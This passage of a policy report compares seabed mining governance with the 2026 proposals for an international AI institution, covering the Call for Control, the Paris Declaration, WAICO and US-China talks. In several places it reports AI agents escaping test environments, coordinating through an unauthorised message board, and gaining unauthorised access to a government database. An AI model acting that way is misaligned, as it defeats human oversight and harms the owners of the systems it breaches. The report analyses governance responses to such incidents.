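The authority now has 172 members (171 states and the European Union). It adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000, for polymetallic sulphides in 2010 and for cobalt-rich crusts in 2012. But it has never authorised commercial mining and has not finished the rules for it, known as exploitation regulations. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that talks on these regulations will continue into 2027.

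In Kingston, Jamaica, in July 2026, delegates worked from the third version of a consolidated draft. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), they made progress on test mining and on defining when a state has "effective control" of a company it sponsors. They still had to settle environmental limits, payments, inspections and how to share any income. One delegate worried that mining might earn the authority too little to make sharing worthwhile. Delegates are still arguing about what should replace the contested royalty rates that negotiators took out of the treaty in 1994.

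The 1994 agreement included a form of pre-commitment to prevent such delay. If a state sponsoring a company requests it, the council is supposed to complete the mining rules within two years. If it doesn't, it must still consider an application and may provisionally approve it. The Pacific island state of Nauru (also listed in the records as Naoero) invoked this provision in 2021. Five years later its delegates complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". The council missed the deadline because it faced no penalty for doing so and many members did not want mining to start.

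The number of countries supporting a moratorium or precautionary pause had grown to 46 by the end of July. They want one because scientists know too little about the damage mining would do. China, Japan and others want the rules finished. Contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the missing regulations.

### Applications made outside the authority

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up American licences under the 1980 act for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had announced weeks earlier that its American subsidiary would apply. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the authority (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The parent company can therefore pursue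 seabed mining under both systems.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has advanced at least two. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early review in June. NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration*, reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. The Metals Company expects a decision on both an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026).

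American officials told the July meeting that a country outside the convention is not bound by Part XI. They see the seabed regime as a contract among its members that leaves everyone else the older freedom of the high seas. France called any activity outside the authority contrary to international law, and Leticia Carvalho, the authority's secretary-general, had said the same when the company announced its plan. The dispute is over whether the ban on unilateral mining has become customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. Near-universal membership supports the authority's position. The United States can reply that it has objected since the 1980s, though its vote in 1970 makes that reply harder to defend.

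*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) separates the rules on who may mine from the duties to prevent pollution. It argues that customary law requires even a state outside the treaty to prevent harm and assess environmental effects before it issues a licence, and that sediment from mining will drift beyond the licensed area. If this is right, the United States has less freedom than it claims, but the authority still cannot send inspectors to an American mine.

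The authority's members have so far responded cautiously. They asked contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, and two subsidiaries of The Metals Company took the authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for such cases. On 18 July the judges ordered the authority to give the companies more information about the procedure behind the inquiry. Two days later the council considered and approved the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's request to extend its exploration contract. Several governments insisted that the approval did not prejudge the inquiry.

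Russia called on the United States to join the convention and supported asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on unilateral mining. China supported the request in principle and wanted the judges to consider how other states could respond. The members could not agree on whether to request the opinion or how to word the questions. Malta, which had started the process in 1967, will coordinate further drafting.

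Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, suggests borrowing from the rules against illegal fishing, under which states can close their ports and markets to a catch even if the ship's own country has accepted no treaty. Similar measures could make seabed metals harder to sell. They would probably deter a company with customers in many countries, but a company selling to the American government or American manufacturers would have less to fear.

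### What early agreement achieved

The authority's defenders can point first to the rule that no state owns the deep seabed, which has lasted since 1970. Congress disclaimed American sovereignty there even in the 1980 act. The United States asserts a right to license mining but not to annex the ocean floor, and annexation was one of the things Pardo feared most.

The authority has also issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These contracts require companies to study the deep sea and report their findings, which the authority keeps in a shared database. The authority has closed thirteen large areas of the main Pacific nodule region to mining. Its technical commission told the July meeting that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily,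 though many needed to explain better how their studies would help predict the effects of mining.

The absence of mining is harder to credit to the authority, because cheap metal from land and the cost of mining several kilometres underwater would have discouraged companies anyway. Those conditions also made the 1994 rewrite easier, because no company had to give up a working mine and no government lost existing income when states abandoned much of the 1982 bargain. If mining had begun in the 1970s, as Pardo expected, the terms might have been much harder to change.

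The case therefore supports agreeing early on a principle and a place to negotiate, but not on prices and quotas for an industry that does not yet exist. It gives less reason to expect that a leading power will join once the others have met its objections. Even so, when the members elected part of the council in July 2026, they chose Italy for one of the consumers' seats on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States became a member.

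## The 2026 calls for an international AI institution

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026, is the closest current counterpart to clause 4 of the Four Nations Declaration, though its signatories promised less. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so an AI institution founded soon might have to begin without the United States, as the seabed authority did, and perhaps without China too.

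### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his reasons a few days before the launch. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, he argued, the government would have stepped in, as NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then put their names to a short text with other leaders. It refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories' three demands, as they stand in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), are addressed to different groups:

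1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

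The demand on companies is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the signatories promised a law. The signatories could start sharing incident reports with each other without anyone's permission. But systems from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, caused several of the recent incidents, so the most useful reports would have to come from those companies or the US government.

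In clause 4, the four governments "recognize the necessity" of an organisation. The leaders who signed the Call in 2026 ask states only to "explore creating" one, which falls just short of an agreement in principle. A government that has promised to explore the idea can decide against it without breaking its word, whereas one that has recognised the necessity can argue about the organisation's form but hardly about whether it should exist.

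The four governments of 1943 also spoke for themselves, whereas the leaders of 2026 addressed all UN member states, more than 170 of which had not signed. Clause 4 set a loose deadline ("at the earliest practicable date"), but the Call sets none. The signatories also want states to build on existing mechanisms, so a reluctant government could say that improving one of those would be enough. Some press coverage has made the Call sound firmer than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes it as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call.

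Twenty governments could have declared an institution necessary without waiting for the United States or China. They may have chosen the weaker verb so that those two countries could join later, or because they had not agreed among themselves.

### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

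By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The text remains open to leaders of other countries.

None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on the launch list. The four governments that signed the 1943 declaration expected to run the organization they promised to create, and all four became permanent members of its Security Council. The 2026 signatories include rich countries and important markets, but they are asking for oversight of systems that companies mostly build elsewhere.

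### What the institution would do

The three functions in the Call depend on one another. Suppose the institution adopted a standard test of whether an AI system can attack a power grid without human help. Evaluators would run the test on each new frontier model, and other states would need some assurance that the evaluators had tested the model the developer actually uses. If a model scored above an agreed threshold, the institution would call governments to a meeting. Without the standard, governments would argue about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and they might never hear that it had if there were no verification.

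Setting standards is the easiest of these tasks to begin without the leading powers. Experts from any group of countries can write a test, and foreign companies may adopt it to sell in those countries.

Verification is much harder, because the models and data centres that matter most are in the United States and China. The signatories wrote "enable verification", which could mean much less than sending inspectors. For example, the institution might publish methods and accredit evaluators while national authorities do the checking.

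Convening states resembles the four powers' promise in clause 5 to consult one another until the new organisation existed. It obliges governments to talk but not to act. The signatories of the 2026 call left open how to define a threshold, who would decide that a model had crossed it, and what the meeting could do about it. If the voting rules treated calling a meeting as a procedural decision, like putting an item on the Security Council's agenda, no single state could block it. A leading power might accept this more easily than inspections, since it could attend the meeting and still refuse everything proposed there.

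### Singapore's framework convention

Speaking to the General Assembly five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a more formal route. He wanted governments to explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that establishes principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. In his speech to the assembly, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

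Unlike in 1943, the first step would itself be a treaty. Governments that ratified it would have legal duties from the start, even if these were mainly to meet and report. This route would also avoid the main mistake of the seabed negotiators, who wrote fees and production limits for an industry that did not yet exist. However, Balakrishnan only suggested exploring the idea, so on this point Singapore went no further than the Call it had signed that week.

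He was clearer about the form the institution should take. Garekar reports that he said AI might need a body to set common technical standards, and that he gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, as examples. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. Instead, he compared safeguards to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast without crashing.

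That comparison should appeal to governments that want AI quickly and fear that safety rules will hold them back. But a body built on it would regulate the race between the United States and China without slowing it. Balakrishnan also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. The planners of the United Nations faced the same difficulty with "sovereign equality" and addressed it by giving the great powers a veto.

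### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in Paris, and the Government of the Netherlands (2026) published the full text. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

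The Paris signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents and early warnings, and what its scope could be. A "mechanism" could be little more than a mailing list. Clause 4 had settled that there would be an organisation, and the Call, though it left that question open, was at least about an institution.

The companies made more concrete promises. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

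Many of these promises are qualified. For instance, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices, so a company could argue that it need not change anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA has a point, since the declaration provides no penalty and names nobody to check compliance. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to be able to shut down their own models, which include some of the most capable in the world, while the Call contains no promise from any company.

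The declaration also brought in more governments. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the Call in September, but in Paris they signed the declaration, which lists the Call and the Security Council's September meeting on AI among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, have therefore endorsed the Call indirectly, though not its demand for an institution.

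Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets, according to allAfrica (2026). This condition would add the penalty that CeSIA finds lacking, but the signatories did not include it in the text.

### The Bridgetown summit

Macron was speaking by video to a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these alone. He asked governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres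 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

Only Guterres's proposal set a deadline. A year is very short for a treaty, though more realistic for a political text. Governments took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention, and nearly two to get from the Four Nations Declaration to a Charter in force. Guterres asked for a framework and for oversight, but did not specify a new organisation to provide that oversight. He will also leave office before the deadline.

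Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more specific. She agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. A small country could demand such terms without an international body, but a company might give up a small market rather than accept them. Barbados would therefore do better negotiating alongside other countries.

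Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which sounds much like the Call. But the summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that countries could share. For many governments, access to AI is at least as urgent as control of it, and they may expect help with access in return for supporting control.

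| Text | Backers | Wording on an institution | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4, October 1943 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union, China | Recognises "the necessity" of an organisation | "Earliest practicable date" |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | "Explore creating" an institution with three functions | None |
| Singapore's speech, 26 September | Singapore, with a similar call from Türkiye | Explore options, including a framework convention | None |
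| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies at signing | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | None |
| Guterres in Bridgetown, 23 November | The secretary-general | Begin discussing a framework with independent oversight | One year |

### The UN bodies already at work

The "existing international mechanisms" in the Call include two that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a report by an advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023. The panel has forty members, who serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. Its reports are meant to inform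 policy without prescribing it.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that it drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Very few other AI meetings have probably included so many governments, and this broad participation is the United Nations' main advantage over the Paris group.

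At the same meeting, the panel released a preliminary report on the opportunities and risks of AI. Hickok and colleagues highlight its evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. In November the panel released a brief on capacity-building, which recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. Much of this useful work concerns AI that people already use rather than the control of frontier models.

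Neither body can currently perform the functions in the Call. The panel can describe a dangerous capability, but it has no right to examine a company's unreleased model. The Dialogue can discuss a threshold but cannot oblige a government to act on it. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the assembly can review them only in 2027 or 2028, which would be the time to give them "more teeth". He did not expect the latest calls to make a material difference at the UN in the short run.

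Governments do not have to wait for the review, however, because any member can put a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. The United States did this with the UN's first resolution on AI, and China later did the same with another. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested starting with detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, a problem that no country can handle alone. The Call and the Paris Declaration both contain promises or requests about incident reports, so a resolution on this subject would already have support.

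### Follow-up and the next secretary-general

Some of the follow-up is happening outside the General Assembly. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement on AI cooperation, undertaking to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rules out any legal rights or obligations. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, which are both missing from the Call, so his plan would at least put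 the question to them.

The United Nations may lack a leader to take the matter up. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto to win its recommendation, which is the Yalta formula adapted to a larger council. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 favourable votes, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight favourable votes, and one permanent member opposed her. The American ambassador has said the council may need "contingency plans", and some diplomats speculate that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't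 agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

No one can therefore know yet what position the next secretary-general will take on an AI institution, and the candidates' public remarks offer only hints. In the General Assembly's dialogues in August, Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness AI's opportunities and A-Baki promised to safeguard human dignity, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). A-Baki later called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons. Most diplomats are now concentrating on two other candidates. The foreign minister of Nusseibeh's country signed the Call, but this reveals little about what she would do, because the Charter forbids a secretary-general from taking instructions from any government.

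The next UN leader will also have little money. The United States owes the organisation billions of dollars, and the UN is cutting budgets, merging agencies and trying to eliminate hundreds of mandates (Lederer, 2026, *What will the next leader of the UN need*). Governments closing UN programmes will want a strong reason to pay for a new institution. If the signatories of the Call want one soon, they will probably have to fund much of it themselves.

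### Can a majority make the leading powers respond?

Supporters of these texts can argue that they are building a majority that the leading powers will eventually have to respond to. The number of governments behind the Paris Declaration doubled in two weeks, and they include close allies of the United States. The signatories also control things that AI companies need. If the European Union and its partners adopted Macron's condition on market access, an American company would have to accept the Paris principles to sell to them, whatever its own government thought. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, which dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips. No signatory has offered to use this kind of influence in support of an institution.

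The opposing view is that a declaration without the United States and China would commit none of the parties whose agreement matters. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow AI development. Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI. Oweke thought that any UN role beyond convening discussions would depend on persuading the American government, which he called "an extremely uphill task". China has its own organisation, WAICO, to promote.

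The earlier cases strongly support the sceptics where a technology affects the balance of power. In 1948 the Soviet Union ignored the General Assembly's large majority for international control of atomic energy, and a larger majority would hardly have changed Stalin's mind. Similarly, calls for verification from twenty or forty governments will not by themselves get inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre.

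The law of the sea is more encouraging for the supporters. Once enough developing countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, the industrial powers had a reason to settle. Most of them joined, but only after the majority had given up much of what it wanted, and the United States stayed out. Unlike that majority, the signatories of 2026 have no treaty that would take effect without the absent states, so Washington and Beijing can ignore them with little consequence.

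The sceptics are right about verification and limits on training, which need the consent of the governments that host the leading developers. They are less convincing on testing standards and incident reports, which companies can adopt without a treaty. Several of the most important companies have already said in Paris that they will. A standards body backed by large markets could therefore start work before either leading power joined, much as the International Monetary Fund did without the Soviet Union.

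## What the United States and China have accepted so far

China has ratified a treaty founding an international AI organisation, but Chinese officials have described nothing in it that would limit frontier AI. The United States rejects global governance of AI, although its government has arranged to examine American models before companies release them. The two governments have begun talking about AI, but only one side has reported much of what they are supposed to have agreed. Inspectors cannot enter an American or Chinese data centre without that country's consent, so how much a new institution could verify depends largely on these positions.

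### China's organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said WAICO would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

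China went from a proposal to a signed treaty in ten days short of a year. The governments that signed the Four Nations Declaration took almost twenty months to get from clause 4 to a signed Charter. China probably moved faster because it did not have to settle the terms with an equally powerful rival, and because the agreement seems to require little of its members.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's members want it to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, says in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards,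 making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and modify.

The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement did not describe WAICO's organs, its voting rules or the number of ratifications required for it to begin. The four governments left the same details out in 1943 because they had not settled them. A treaty normally settles them, so WAICO's founders presumably know the answers. A government thinking of joining will want to know whether China has a veto and whether a majority could adopt a standard that China opposes.

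The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify it and promised to keep working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for countries in the Global South (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). WAICO therefore has a signed treaty but is not yet operating.

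### Who joined, and what WAICO could do

Most of the first members were in Africa (10 countries) or Asia (12, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan), according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, Guo counted 38 founding members.

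That is almost twice as many countries as backed the Call for Control at its launch. Two permanent members of the Security Council, China and Russia, have joined WAICO, whereas none backed the Call. The United States has not joined, and neither the July reports nor the later list of signatories names any EU country. Kazakhstan signed both texts, so at least one government sees no conflict between them. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

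Most members have probably joined for access to the technology. Xi Jinping, China's president, presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and that every nation needed a seat at the table. China had designed the organisation, and the United States, the other leading AI power, had not joined it.

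The functions officials have described would not give WAICO power over frontier AI. They do not include testing models before release, inspecting data centres or calling a meeting when a system crosses a capability threshold. WAICO's technical standards might eventually cover safety tests. But supporting open-source AI, as promised, would make control harder, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

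WAICO's role could still grow, as the IAEA's did when governments widened its inspection duties, but both superpowers belonged to the IAEA at the time. If WAICO began inspecting AI developers without the United States as a member, it could check Chinese companies but not the American ones that worry China, so Beijing would have little reason to agree.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Some Chinese writing on the dangers of AI goes well beyond WAICO's published aims. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this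 the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

An essay does not commit a ministry, but the party's own theory journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered it nonsense, and Chinese diplomats can now cite it if they want to propose limits. Beijing could also respond to the warning purely at home, by tightening its control over Chinese developers while accepting no foreign checks. Three days after the ratification, Guo spoke of opportunities and shared benefits, and Cao and Sun's report of his remarks includes nothing about loss of control.

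### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its Security Council presidency in September 2026 to call a meeting on AI and international security. It was the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. French officials argued that AI gives more people expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes.

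Recent incidents helped their case. The UN's scientific panel had just published details of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database.

The Council heard from the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure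 to warn each other of new threats.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models and verify their capabilities. Governments could do most of this without creating a new organisation. However, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also proposed a global AI body, and that the Call for Control echoes this proposal.

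Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits.

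At a UN Security Council meeting on AI, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and for giving equal weight to development and security (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the United States and China took "opposite positions" at the meeting.

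The United States and China disagreed about the United Nations' role, but it is less clear that they disagreed about what each would have to accept. As long as the United States refuses global oversight, China can support the idea without facing a request to admit inspectors. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both supported nuclear disarmament in principle, but each rejected the other's first step. China has not had to reveal whether it would let foreign evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model, and nothing in WAICO's published functions would require it to.

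Russia's position is closer to the American one than its membership of WAICO suggests. Its deputy ambassador said that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He added that any dialogue should take place between governments and proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would let any participant, including Russia, block a decision.

### What the United States refuses abroad and requires at home

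Kratsios had rejected international oversight at least twice before. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and warned that adopting AI could not bring a better future under bureaucracy and central control, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

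His wording was a little different in September 2026, when he said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This implies that dialogue itself is acceptable, though it may only be a softer refusal. But the United States agreed to a dialogue with China the same month, so the distinction between dialogue and governance had some practical use.

The Trump administration gave its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* summarises. Officials complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence in them. The administration prefers to spread American technology until American standards become the norm, and an executive order of the same month promotes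 exports of American AI for this purpose.

If that works, the United States will have helped set the world's rules without needing to win a vote. WAICO is competing to do something similar through its work on technical standards, which gives officials in Washington another reason to distrust an organisation based in Shanghai. But a country that buys American models accepts the technology as supplied, without learning about incidents inside American laboratories or getting a say in how the companies test. After a year of such incidents, it may want that information and influence more than anything else.

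President Trump was blunter than his adviser, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in the week of the Council meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even with Xi's. The White House was in a minority. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But many of those speakers asked for access as well as control, and American officials can offer access without accepting control.

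The same administration has intervened much more at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

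American officials therefore already accept that a government may need to see a powerful model before the public does, and they have shown that they can take one off the market. An international agreement on frontier AI would require both from its members, but the administration objects to foreigners having a part in the decision.

The United States has moved towards national testing, the first phase of Belfield's plan for an international AI agency, but it is keeping even the rules of its testing framework private. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other governments can hardly build on American tests without knowing what they are.

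### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met later in September, and the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement on incidents a "narrow" deal.

A channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take this for an American attack and retaliate. With a channel, American officials could quickly tell them what had happened and how to block the agent. The two governments would first have to agree on which events to report, how soon, and whether a company must tell its own government first. They would also have to believe each other, which is difficult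 because a real attacker could give the same explanation.

The channel resembles the promise to consult in clause 5 of the Four Nations Declaration. But clause 5 followed a commitment to a general organisation, whereas the United States and China have arranged to consult without promising to create any organisation.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The two phrases are compatible, but a guardrail could be anything from a shared test to a ban, and governments could pursue human control with or without shared rules.

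Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, China could later deny the promise or read it narrowly, with no text to settle the matter. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved in each decision without really making it.

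| Subject | Form | Who has stated it | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Written treaty with 38 founding members, ratified by China | China and the other founders | Voting rules, and any power over frontier AI |
| Government access to models before release | Written executive order | The United States, for American companies | How the framework works |
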